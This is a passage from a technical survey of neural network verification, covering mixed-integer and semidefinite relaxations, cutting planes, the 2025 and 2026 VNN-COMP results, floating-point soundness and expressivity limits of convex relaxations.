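| CIFAR-10, trained for verification | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Allowing 200 times as much time certified at most another 8% of the images. Network size did not reliably predict how hard verification was. Verification took 2 seconds per image on the last network, which has 107,496 ReLUs, but on the first, which has 500, it left half the images undecided after an average of 1,026 seconds. However, the larger network classified only 29% of unperturbed images correctly.

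Liao and colleagues return to mixed-integer programming for the hard cases. A variable p that must be 0 or 1 encodes an unstable ReLU exactly:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ up,  y ≤ z − l(1 − p).

With p = 0 the constraints force y = 0, and with p = 1 they force y = z. If p can take any value between 0 and 1, the two upper limits allow the largest y when they are equal, at p = (z − l)/(u − l). That gives y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the chord. Allowing fractional p therefore turns the exact encoding into the triangle relaxation.

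A solver need not make this change for every neuron. Liao and colleagues first run α,β-CROWN with a short time limit. For the images it leaves undecided, they compute each neuron's bounds with a small mixed-integer program that keeps only the most important ReLUs exact. They choose these ReLUs from the solution of a single linear program. This method needs about a sixth as many binary variables as an earlier selection rule to reach the same accuracy.

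On the hard networks, this hybrid left 8% to 15% of images undecided, compared with 20% to 58% for α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier, with the 2,000-second limit. The hybrid averaged 46 to 420 seconds per image. Its mixed-integer stage is incomplete because most ReLUs keep their triangle relaxations.

Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, use fewer binary variables while keeping the encoding exact. They write ReLU(z) as ½(z + |z|). When minimising, an absolute value with a positive coefficient needs no binary variable, because the minimisation already drives the term representing |z| down to its exact value. Only ReLUs with negative coefficients in the last hidden layer need one when minimising, and only those with positive coefficients need one when maximising. Computing both bounds of an output therefore takes half as many binary variables in total as the standard encoding.

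The same fact explains the earlier examples. Both ReLUs in |x₁ − x₂| have positive coefficients, so splitting them was unnecessary. In the example with four leaves, only the ReLU of 1 − 2x has a negative coefficient. Splitting that neuron alone, with a well-chosen slope for the other, gives bounds of 1/6 and 1/2 and proves the property without multipliers.

The saving does not carry over directly to earlier layers, because their outputs feed into later ReLUs. The *SART* verifier therefore treats each hidden layer in turn as the last one and computes tight bounds for the next layer, which leaves fewer unstable neurons in later layers. In experiments, this lowered the timeout rate by up to 40% compared with *Beta-CROWN*. Xu, Zhang and Du also argue that, assuming P ≠ NP, the number of variables in earlier layers cannot be reduced further. That assumption rules out a polynomial-time method for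 all networks, but it does not by itself rule out saving a fixed share of the variables.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares verifiers each year on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools. A version of α,β-CROWN that included clipping won, ahead of NeuralSAT, which combines bounds with techniques from logic solvers.

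α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026 among 13 tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. These are selected results from the main track, which had 3,373 problems.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2,278.6 |
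| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 665.3 |

Vibecheck, in second place, is a new verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines tuned backward bounds, mixed-integer solving and branch and bound on a GPU.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never branches. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. This fits the theory, since branching matters most for true properties that the first bound fails to prove. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of branching, because SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and entered fewer benchmarks.

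α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems, but that figure depends on which problems the participants proposed and voted for. Liao and colleagues argue that the competition has favoured problems that verifiers can solve within tens of seconds. A new 2026 benchmark responds to this concern. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for networks trained to be certifiable, with 1,000 seconds for each. It timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5%, and on 14% for one wide CIFAR-10 network. The benchmark includes a sample of these unsolved cases.

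### Completeness on a real computer

A completeness theorem guarantees an answer given enough time, but every competition result is obtained under a time limit. The theorems also assume exact arithmetic, while most verifiers use floating-point numbers. The 32-bit format has no number between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, so evaluating 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0. Subtracting first gives 1. Computing a backward bound requires adding thousands of terms, so rounding can turn a slightly negative bound into a positive one and cause the verifier to accept a false property.

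Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge, because two programs can compute slightly different outputs for the same network and input. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the version with the tolerance. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If its output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

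Some benchmarks test whether verifiers are sound in practice. SoundnessBench contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find, so a verifier that declares the property true for one of these counterexamples' inputs is wrong. Another benchmark translates 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks with one hidden layer. The correct verdict for each is known in advance.

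In 2026, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for the verifier nnenum and 1 for α,β-CROWN. A tool called Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. These counts include missing counterexamples, so they do not show how many false proofs each tool produced.

A separate check of the proof would remove the need to trust the verifier. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, describes one possible proof format, which records the tree of splits and, for each leaf, a list of non-negative multipliers. Multiplying the leaf's inequalities by these multipliers and adding the results must give either a positive lower bound on g or a contradiction. The checker uses exact fractions and needs no optimisation, so it can be much simpler than the verifier.

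The empty leaf in the earlier example has a proof of this kind. Its constraints are 1 − 3x ≥ 0 and 1 − 2x ≤ 0. Multiplying them by 2 and 3 gives 6x ≤ 2 and 6x ≥ 3, which contradict each other. For leaves that still contain triangles, the checker would also need a proof of the limits used to draw them. Gokavarapu proves that the scheme is sound but reports no experiments. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

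## 2022–2026: Adding joint constraints to the recursion

Splitting a neuron makes it exact but can double the number of branches. A verifier can instead tighten the bound within each branch by adding constraints that link several neurons, which the triangle relaxation and box hull of a single neuron cannot express.

### Relaxing neurons in groups

An earlier example, |x₁ + x₂ − 1| + |x₁ − x₂| on the unit square, never exceeds 1, but the relaxed maximum was 2 even with a box hull for each of its four ReLUs. Let z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Over the square, the pairs (z₁, z₂) fill the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 1, so the two values cannot both be large. Since ReLU(z) = ½(z + |z|), it follows that

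ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ ½(z₁ + z₂ + 1).

The two separate chords add up to ½(z₁ + z₂ + 2), which is ½ higher than the joint bound. The ReLUs of −z₁ and −z₂ satisfy the same joint inequality with the signs of z₁ and z₂ reversed. Adding the two joint inequalities gives an upper bound of 1, the exact answer.

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced the k-ReLU framework, which finds such constraints for groups of k ReLUs in the same layer. The method starts from a flat-sided region containing all the values entering the group. Once the sign of every input is fixed, all k ReLUs are linear, so their joint graph consists of at most 2ᵏ flat-sided pieces. The method takes the convex hull of these pieces and adds its inequalities to the triangle program, which a linear-programming solver then solves to optimality.

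*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) reports that relaxing ReLUs jointly in groups of two and three reduced the volume of the output region by 7 and 9 orders of magnitude, respectively, compared with DeepPoly. For a classifier with ten outputs, 9 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 8 per output. On one network, k-ReLU certified 506 input regions, compared with 316 for a verifier that relaxed neurons one at a time.

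Most of the computation goes into finding the hulls. *PRIMA* (2021) splits each hull computation into lower-dimensional ones and solves them approximately. Its constraints are slightly weaker for each group, but it can cover many more groups in the same time. It also handles activation functions other than the ReLU. Mao and colleagues prove that multi-neuron relaxations are also incomplete, so grouping does not remove the barrier entirely.

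### Cutting planes in the backward pass

Mixed-integer solvers have long tightened their relaxations with *cutting planes*, or cuts, which are linear inequalities that every true solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. For a ReLU network, a cut can involve the input z and output y of any neuron, as well as the 0-or-1 variable p that indicates whether the neuron is active. A joint constraint on a group of ReLUs is a cut that uses only the z and y values of one layer.

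GCP-CROWN, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, developed, brings arbitrary cuts into backward substitution. Write a cut as A ≤ d, where A is a linear expression in these variables. For any multiplier β ≥ 0,

g ≥ g + β(A − d),

because A − d is never positive. The backward pass adds β times each coefficient in A when it reaches the corresponding variable, and subtracts βd from the constant. Gradient ascent tunes the multipliers together with the slopes of the lower lines, as *Beta-CROWN* does for split constraints.

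In the four-ReLU example, suppose the specification requires the output to stay below 1.2. With chords alone, the backward bound is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. Giving each joint inequality a multiplier of 1 cancels every coefficient on the ReLUs and their inputs. The bound becomes 1.2 − ½ − ½ = 0.2, which is the exact optimum, obtained without a solver.

Cuts on p change the upper line itself. If a neuron's output has a negative coefficient a, and the cuts contribute a coefficient c on its p, the bound becomes

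ay + cp ≥ −w(z − l), with w = (|a|u − c)/(u − l),

when c lies between |a|l and |a|u. With c = 0, this is the ordinary chord. For larger c the right-hand side is 0, and for smaller c it is c − |a|z.

GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from CPLEX, a commercial mixed-integer solver, with branching switched off. CPLEX searches for cuts on the CPU while the GPU runs branch and bound, and each new cut applies to every branch. The table gives average times and numbers of branches for three sets of 100 CIFAR-10 problems. The middle column shows results for a mixed-integer solver that does the whole search using α-CROWN's intermediate bounds.

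| Network | *Beta-CROWN* | Mixed-integer solver | GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 118 s (208,018) | 336 s (8,523) | 4.1 s (2,581) |
| Wide | 78 s (116,913) | 204 s (2,029) | 3.0 s (2,095) |
| Deep | 5.7 s (41) | 77 s (1,364) | 3.9 s (111) |

GCP-CROWN solved all 300 problems. Beta-CROWN timed out on three problems for the base network and two for the wide one. Each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, so timeouts make up over 90% of its average time on each network. On the problems it solved, it averaged about 10 seconds for the base network and 6 seconds for the wide one. Cuts therefore helped most on a few very hard problems.

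On a harder set from the 2021 competition, attacks failed to refute 27 of 30 properties. GCP-CROWN proved 22 or 23 of them (the paper gives both figures), while the best competitors that year proved 11.

### Cuts from finished branches

On large networks, a mixed-integer solver may run out of time before it returns any cuts. BICCOS, the method that Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, present, takes its cuts from the branch-and-bound search instead. Suppose the verifier has proved the property in the branch where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so

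p₁ + p₃ ≥ 1.

In general, the sum of p over the branch's active neurons, minus the sum over its inactive neurons, must be at most the number of active neurons minus one.

Such a cut keeps every possible counterexample, but it also removes real inputs on which the property holds. The resulting bound can therefore be higher than the exact optimum. For x between −1 and 1, let

g(x) = 1 + ½ReLU(x) − x,

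whose exact optimum is ½, at x = 1. The branch x ≥ 0 has a bound of ½, so the verifier closes it and adds the cut p ≤ 0. The linear program with this cut allows only x ≤ 0, and its optimum is 1. This number is a bound on g over the inputs still in doubt, which is enough for a verdict but not for estimating the minimum of g.

The same example shows that the backward pass does not always reach the optimum of the linear program with cuts. The published formula uses only p ≥ 0 here, so it returns at most ½ for any multiplier. The linear program also combines y ≥ x with y ≤ p, which forces x ≤ 0. The theorems for GCP-CROWN and BICCOS therefore guarantee only a lower bound on that program's optimum.

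Used as they are, these cuts do nothing in the tree that produced them. If the verifier split neuron 1 first, every branch on the other side already has p₁ = 1, so the cut holds there automatically. BICCOS has two ways around this:

- It tries to shorten the cut by dropping some of the branch's splits and computing the bound again. If the property still holds with only neuron 3 inactive, the cut becomes p₃ ≥ 1, which also helps where neuron 1 is active. BICCOS keeps splits with positive multipliers and drops those that improved the bound least.
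- Before the main search, it grows several shallow trees that split different neurons. A cut from one tree can tighten the bounds in the others. BICCOS then continues with the tree it has expanded most often.

It also explores branches close to the root first, because they have fewer splits and produce shorter cuts.

The table compares the methods on 200 images per network and gives average times per image. A and B denote two convolutional designs. The PRIMA figures come from earlier runs on other hardware.

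| Network | PRIMA | *Beta-CROWN* | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 44.5% (136 s) | 71.0% (3.5 s) | 70.5% (7.3 s) | 75.5% (13 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, A | 41.5% (4.8 s) | 45.5% (5.2 s) | 48.5% (4.8 s) | 49.0% (4.3 s) | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, B | 38.0% (344 s) | 47.5% (6.4 s) | 49.0% (10 s) | 54.5% (18 s) | 65.0% |

The BICCOS column also includes cuts from a mixed-integer solver when the network is small enough. On the last network, cuts from finished branches alone raised the certified share from 47.5% to 52.0%. Searching several trees brought it to 52.5%, and the full combination brought it to 54.5%.

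The gains were smaller on image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters. BICCOS proved 125 properties on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and 140 on TinyImageNet, compared with 119 and 135 for *Beta-CROWN*. With cuts from the mixed-integer solver alone, the totals were 119 and 134, no better than those for *Beta-CROWN*.

### Constraining only a few neurons

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, use joint constraints before any branching, but only for two or three neurons. They choose these neurons with a score adapted from rules for deciding which neuron to split. For d neurons, the method considers sums in which each neuron's term has coefficient −1, 0 or 1, with at least two non-zero. There are 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 such sums, or 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

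To find a valid constant for each inequality, the method bounds the sum separately for every combination of active and inactive neurons and keeps the weakest bound. A linear-programming solver then uses the inequalities to tighten the bounds throughout the network. The result approximates the optimum of a single-neuron program with a few joint constraints added.

In their worked example, the goal is to prove that a network with two inputs has a non-negative output. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15. Eight joint inequalities on two ReLUs raise it to 0.1, which proves the property. Constraining all the unstable neurons in pairs takes 12 inequalities and gives the same bound. The true minimum is 12.1, so both bounds are very loose. The proof succeeds only because DeepPoly's bound was already close to zero.

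Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and ran it on 344 robustness problems with a time limit of almost four hours each.

| Initial bounds | Problems solved | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints on selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint constraints on nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

Constraining nearly all the neurons usually took too long, but on a network that multiplies pairs of neurons and ends in a softmax, it solved all 36 problems, while the selective version solved 29. The baseline is Marabou with DeepPoly's bounds, so these results do not show how the method would compare with α,β-CROWN.

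### From linear to semidefinite programs

Instead of adding inequalities for particular groups, a *semidefinite program* can represent products between neurons. A ReLU has a short description that uses a product: y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y(y − z) ≤ 0.

The first two conditions make both factors of the product non-negative, so the third forces one of them to be zero.

A linear program cannot multiply variables, but it can treat each product as a variable of its own. For one neuron, the products of 1, z and y form a symmetric matrix:

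| | 1 | z | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | z | y |
| **z** | z | z² | zy |
| **y** | y | zy | y² |

Replacing the entries z², zy and y² with separate variables makes the third condition linear, because it only requires the y² entry to be at most the zy entry. The new variables must still satisfy some of the inequalities that the products satisfy. For any numbers a, b and c, the square (a + bz + cy)² is non-negative, and expanding it gives a linear inequality in the entries. A matrix that satisfies all these inequalities is *positive semidefinite*. A semidefinite program is a linear program with this requirement added.

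The relaxation admits false solutions because the requirement allows the entries to be averages of products over a random choice of z and y, not only products of actual numbers. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, applied this relaxation to ReLU networks and obtained meaningful guarantees on three networks whose training had not taken it into account.

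The matrix can include products between different neurons, so it captures some of the dependence that triangles omit. The solving time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues list an average of more than 20 hours per image, with 43.4% of images certified, for a semidefinite solver on the MNIST network in the earlier table.

### Zhang's exactness test

In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Richard Zhang (2020) studied when this relaxation gives the exact optimum of the original problem. He considered a variant of verification that seeks the smallest change to an input x̂, measured in Euclidean distance, that brings the network's output within a distance r of a target t. The usual attack problem, which only requires a rival label to score higher than the correct one, is the limit of this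 variant as r goes to infinity. An exactness result for finite r therefore does not apply to the usual problem.

The entries of a positive semidefinite matrix are the dot products of some set of vectors, so the relaxation in effect replaces the numbers 1, x and y with vectors **e**, **x** and **y**. The solution is genuine exactly when **x** and **y** both lie along **e**, because they then behave like ordinary numbers.

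For one neuron, the condition **y**·(**y** − **x**) ≤ 0 confines **y** to a ball whose diameter runs from the origin to **x**. The other two conditions cut this ball down to a cap. The cap must contain a point within r of the target t**e**. When 0 < r < t, the vectors **x** that meet this requirement form a region bounded by one branch of a hyperbola. The relaxed problem is to find the point in this region closest to x̂**e**. The relaxation is exact if and only if that point lies on the hyperbola's axis, which runs along **e**.

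In the one-neuron problem with t > 0, this happens exactly when

r ≥ t  or  r < t/(1 − min(0, x̂/t)).

When t = 1 and x̂ = −1, the relaxation is exact if r < ½ or r ≥ 1. With r = 0.4, the input must rise to 0.6, and both the exact and relaxed answers are 1.6. With r = 0.8, the input must rise to 0.2, so the exact answer is 1.2. The relaxed answer is only 1.04, because the closest point on the hyperbola is off the axis.

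Zhang extends the result to a layer ReLU(Wx), where each neuron contributes its own hyperbola. The theorem guarantees exactness in two cases. In the trivial case, the output at x̂ is already within r of the target t, so no change is needed. In the other, r is less than t_min/(2(1 + κ)), where t_min is the smallest entry of t and κ depends on the weights, and every entry of Wx̂ − t is smaller in absolute value than t_min²/(2rκ). The matrix WWᵀ must also be invertible.

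These assumptions are quite restrictive, although Zhang calls them mild. Since r is less than half of every target entry, any output within r of the target has only positive entries. Every neuron must therefore be active, so the original problem is already convex. The theorem shows that the relaxation finds the solution to this convex problem, but it doesn't show that the relaxation solves cases with undecided signs.

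Adding a layer can break exactness even if it does not change the network's function. ReLU(ReLU(x)) equals ReLU(x), so with t = 1, x̂ = −1 and r = 0.4 the exact answer is still 1.6. In the relaxation, however, the first neuron's output no longer has to lie in a ball around the target. It only has to lie in a region bounded by a hyperbola, where a vector can tilt away from the axis without becoming much longer. If θ is the angle of tilt, the relaxed distance is

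0.84/(0.4 + cos θ) + cos θ.

This is 1.6 at θ = 0 but falls to about 1.43 when cos θ is about 0.52.

Zhang tested the relaxation on an MNIST convolutional network, using the outputs of the same layers on another image as targets. Zhang reports that it was exact in 100% of cases for one layer and 0% for two or more, apart from numerical problems at very small and very large r. The theorem's second case does not allow zeros in the target, but ReLU outputs usually include them, so exactness for one layer seems to extend well beyond what Zhang proved.

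### Turning a semidefinite bound into a line

Semidefinite relaxations are especially useful when the allowed inputs form a Euclidean ball. Backward substitution computes its bounding lines over a box that contains the ball. With n inputs, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for a 784-pixel MNIST image.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, avoid the box without solving a large semidefinite program. Consider ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) on the disc of radius 1 around the origin, where the true maximum is √2, or about 1.41. The function equals

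½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(|x₁| + |x₂|).

The two chords bound |x₁| and |x₂| by 1 separately, so the second part is at most 1 and the final bound is 1.71. On the disc, however, |x₁| + |x₂| is at most √2. This lowers the constant in the linear upper bound from 1 to 0.71 and leaves the slope unchanged. The new bound is ½(x₁ + x₂) + 0.71, and its maximum on the disc is the exact value, 1.41.

The general formula has the same form. For a layer whose inputs z lie in a ball of radius ρ around ẑ, and for any slopes v and any λ > 0,

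**c·ReLU(z) ≥ v·z − ½[λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ],**

where φᵢ is the smallest of cᵢ − vᵢ − λẑᵢ, vᵢ + λẑᵢ and 0. Here λ is the multiplier on the ball constraint in the dual of the layer's semidefinite relaxation. That dual splits into conditions on 2 × 2 matrices, which can be solved by hand, so λ is the only unknown left. SDP-CROWN takes the slopes from α-CROWN, replaces the constant and continues the backward pass. Gradient ascent tunes one λ per layer alongside the slopes.

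For fixed slopes, the best λ attains the optimum of the layer's semidefinite relaxation. If the ball is centred at zero, Chiu and colleagues prove that this optimum is also the true minimum of c·ReLU(z) − v·z over the ball. The constant can be up to √n times smaller in magnitude than the constant from chords. These results do not make the bound exact for a whole network, or equal to the optimum of a semidefinite program that covers all the layers together.

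Only one network in their experiments, a fully connected MNIST classifier, was small enough for a full semidefinite solver. They allowed its inputs to change by up to 1.0 in Euclidean distance.

| Method | Images certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 1.5% | 1.2 s |
| Triangle programs at every neuron (LP-ALL) | 9% | 75 s |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 2.5 s |
| *Beta-CROWN* | 36% | 302 s |
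| GCP-CROWN | 41% | 173 s |
| Full semidefinite relaxation | 53% | 0.3 hours |

SDP-CROWN did far better than the triangle programs, so it passed Salman and colleagues' barrier for layer-wise relaxations. But it certified many fewer images than the full relaxation did, which does not support the paper's claim that its tightness approaches that of semidefinite methods. The full relaxation's 53% may also be too high. In a 2026 follow-up that reused the network and settings, the network classified only 50.5% of images correctly under attack. If the 200 test images were the same, the full relaxation's solver wrongly certified at least five of them.

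SDP-CROWN's advantage was much larger on convolutional networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, it certified 63.5% of images, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN and 6% for BICCOS. All these networks were trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how far a change in the input can move the output. Multiplying the layers' individual Lipschitz constants was enough to certify 47.5%.

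### Keeping the shape of each layer's inputs

SDP-CROWN relies on that training because it has to enclose the values entering each layer in a ball or an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. Multiplying by a weight matrix can turn a ball into a thin, tilted ellipsoid. Suppose x lies in the unit disc and

z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂.

The difference z₁ − z₂ is then at most 0.2, and so is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). SDP-CROWN encloses the thin ellipse in a circle of radius √2, where z₁ − z₂ can reach 2. Adding the limits on each coordinate still allows z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the difference between the ReLUs can be 1.

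*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added the constraint that z must equal Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. For a Euclidean ball of inputs, this constraint describes the values entering the first layer exactly. The method also tunes the slopes v freely, whereas SDP-CROWN restricts them to α-CROWN's choices.

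The added constraint produces a large semidefinite condition, which requires a number σ to be at least the largest eigenvalue of a matrix M. To avoid solving it, the method requires σ to be at least every row sum of M, with off-diagonal entries taken in absolute value. This is sufficient because no eigenvalue can exceed the largest such sum. The rows of

| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |

sum to 3 and 6, but the largest eigenvalue is 5. Rescaling can close this gap. Giving the second coordinate twice the weight of the first changes the sums to 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and 4 + 2 × ½ = 5. The method tunes these weights too. Since the row sums may still exceed the largest eigenvalue, its bound approximates the optimum of the layer's semidefinite relaxation from below.

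The table gives the share of images certified and the average time per image, with a limit of 150 seconds for methods that branch. The first two networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants, and the last three were not.

| Network and radius | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image method | With branching | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 1.5% (1.4 s) | 40.5% (58 s) | 32.5% (1.9 s) | 44% (2.1 s) | 49.5% (8.4 s) | 50.5% |
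| CIFAR-10, large, 8/255 | 2.5% (11 s) | 6% (140 s) | 63.5% (39 s) | 66.5% (7.7 s) | 70.5% (14 s) | 72.5% |
| MNIST, normal training, 0.15 | 3% (2.3 s) | 30.5% (112 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 0% (2.5 s) | 3.5% (147 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 32/255 | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 13.5% (123 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) | 63.5% |

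On the first two networks, the propagated balls were already nearly tight, so the new constraint helped little, and most of the benefit came from tuning the slopes freely. On the other three, Chiu and colleagues applied the new constraint only to the first layer, but even before branching, the method certified 27 to 57.5 percentage points more images than SDP-CROWN.

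## 2024–2026: Limits proved for all convex relaxations

Joint constraints, cuts and semidefinite bounds all bring the relaxed optimum closer to the exact one on particular networks, but this does not show whether some convex relaxation could be exact on every network. The first theoretical work on this problem studied the easier question of whether a given function can be computed by at least one ReLU network that the relaxation bounds exactly.

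### Choosing a network to suit the relaxation

Different networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may be exact for one and loose for another. Take the function that equals 1 for negative x, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two networks that compute it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)  and  ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic gives the first network a range of −1 to 2, because it allows ReLU(x) to be 2 while ReLU(x − 1) is 0. It gives the second a range of 0 to 1, which is correct. The inner ReLU stops the output from rising above 1, and the outer one stops it from falling below 0.

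*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) used this kind of clipping to prove that, for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the region.

The construction cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Each slice has a subnetwork whose output is clipped to between 0 and 1, with 1 where f is well above the slice and 0 where f is well below it. The full network adds up the slices. On any given box, interval arithmetic is exact for slices well below the minimum of f or well above its maximum. Only two slices near the minimum and two near the maximum can add to the error, so the total error at each end is at most δ.

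Each subnetwork is a clipped sum of bumps on a fine grid. A bump equals 1 on one grid rectangle and falls to 0 before the next grid points. The sum includes a bump for every rectangle on which f is high enough. Any box where f is well above the slice therefore lies in a region where some bump equals 1, and interval arithmetic gives exactly 1 for the subnetwork there.

Such a network could be enormous. A grid with ten cells per side has 66 intervals in each coordinate, counting single points as intervals. A slice might therefore need up to 66² = 4,356 bumps for two inputs and more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ for a 784-pixel image. Baader, Mirman and Vechev claim only that the network exists, and leave open its size and how to train it. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to a wider class of activation functions.

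Making the error exactly zero is harder. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2022 that no ReLU network that computes |x| has exact interval bounds on every interval. For x between −s and s, the upper bound for the obvious network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is 2s, which is twice the true maximum however small s is.

### Functions of one input

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked the same question about tighter relaxations. They require the bounds on a network's output to equal its true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. For piecewise linear functions of one input, the table shows whether every function in a class has a network that meets this requirement.

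| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly, lower slope always 0 or always 1 | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| All ReLUs in a layer jointly | yes | yes | yes |

An increasing function is a sum of clipped steps that all rise from left to right. Every step is lowest at the left end of an interval and highest at the right end, so adding their separate bounds gives the function's exact bounds on that interval.

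A convex function needs only one hidden layer, with a ReLU at each kink. Each ReLU's chord joins its values at the two ends of the interval, so the chords add up to the chord of the whole function, which is the tightest concave upper bound. The lower sides of the triangles match the ReLUs exactly.

The triangle relaxation is also exact for more of the networks that compute a given function. For example, |x| equals −x + 2ReLU(x). With a lower slope of 0, the bound on its minimum over −1 to 1 is −1, while the triangle gives the correct value, 0. In general, the ReLU at each kink can be active to the left or to the right, so a function with ten kinks has 1,024 networks of this kind, and the triangle is exact for all of them. Fixing the slope at 0 gives exact bounds only for the network in which every ReLU is active on the side away from the function's minimum. Baader, Müller and colleagues suggest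 that training with tighter relaxations could therefore give better networks, if the difficulties in optimising those bounds can be overcome.

### The maximum of two inputs

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation does not always give exact bounds, even for max(x₁, x₂). This function never decreases when an input increases, so its minimum and maximum over a box are at opposite corners and can be found without optimisation. But for the usual network, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the unit square, where the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computing the maximum has exact triangle bounds on every box.

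The proof supposes that an exact network exists and simplifies it until it becomes the usual one:

1. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions. Some point on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ therefore has a small square around it in which each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. In a small enough square, the intermediate bounds also show which ReLUs never switch.
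2. The input of a ReLU that switches on the diagonal is zero there and linear on each side, so it depends only on z = x₁ − x₂.
3. Any sum or nesting of such ReLUs equals γz + αReLU(z) for some numbers γ and α. Substituting this expression never loosens the triangle bounds, because the triangle gives its exact convex hull. Repeating the substitution layer by layer leaves b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + αReLU(z).
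4. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On a square of side s, its upper bound is too high by s/2. The original network's bound is at least as loose, which contradicts the assumption that it was exact.

This is consistent with the 2019 theorem because the size of the square depends on the network. A more elaborate network can have an error below any chosen δ, but it cannot have zero error on every box.

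The result does not cover the box hull, which is exact for this network. Baader, Müller and colleagues count the box hull as a multi-neuron relaxation.

### The strongest layer-wise relaxation

In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao and colleagues ask whether a strong enough multi-neuron relaxation could be exact for every network. They begin with P₁, the strongest relaxation that links only neighbouring layers, where weight layers and ReLU layers count separately.

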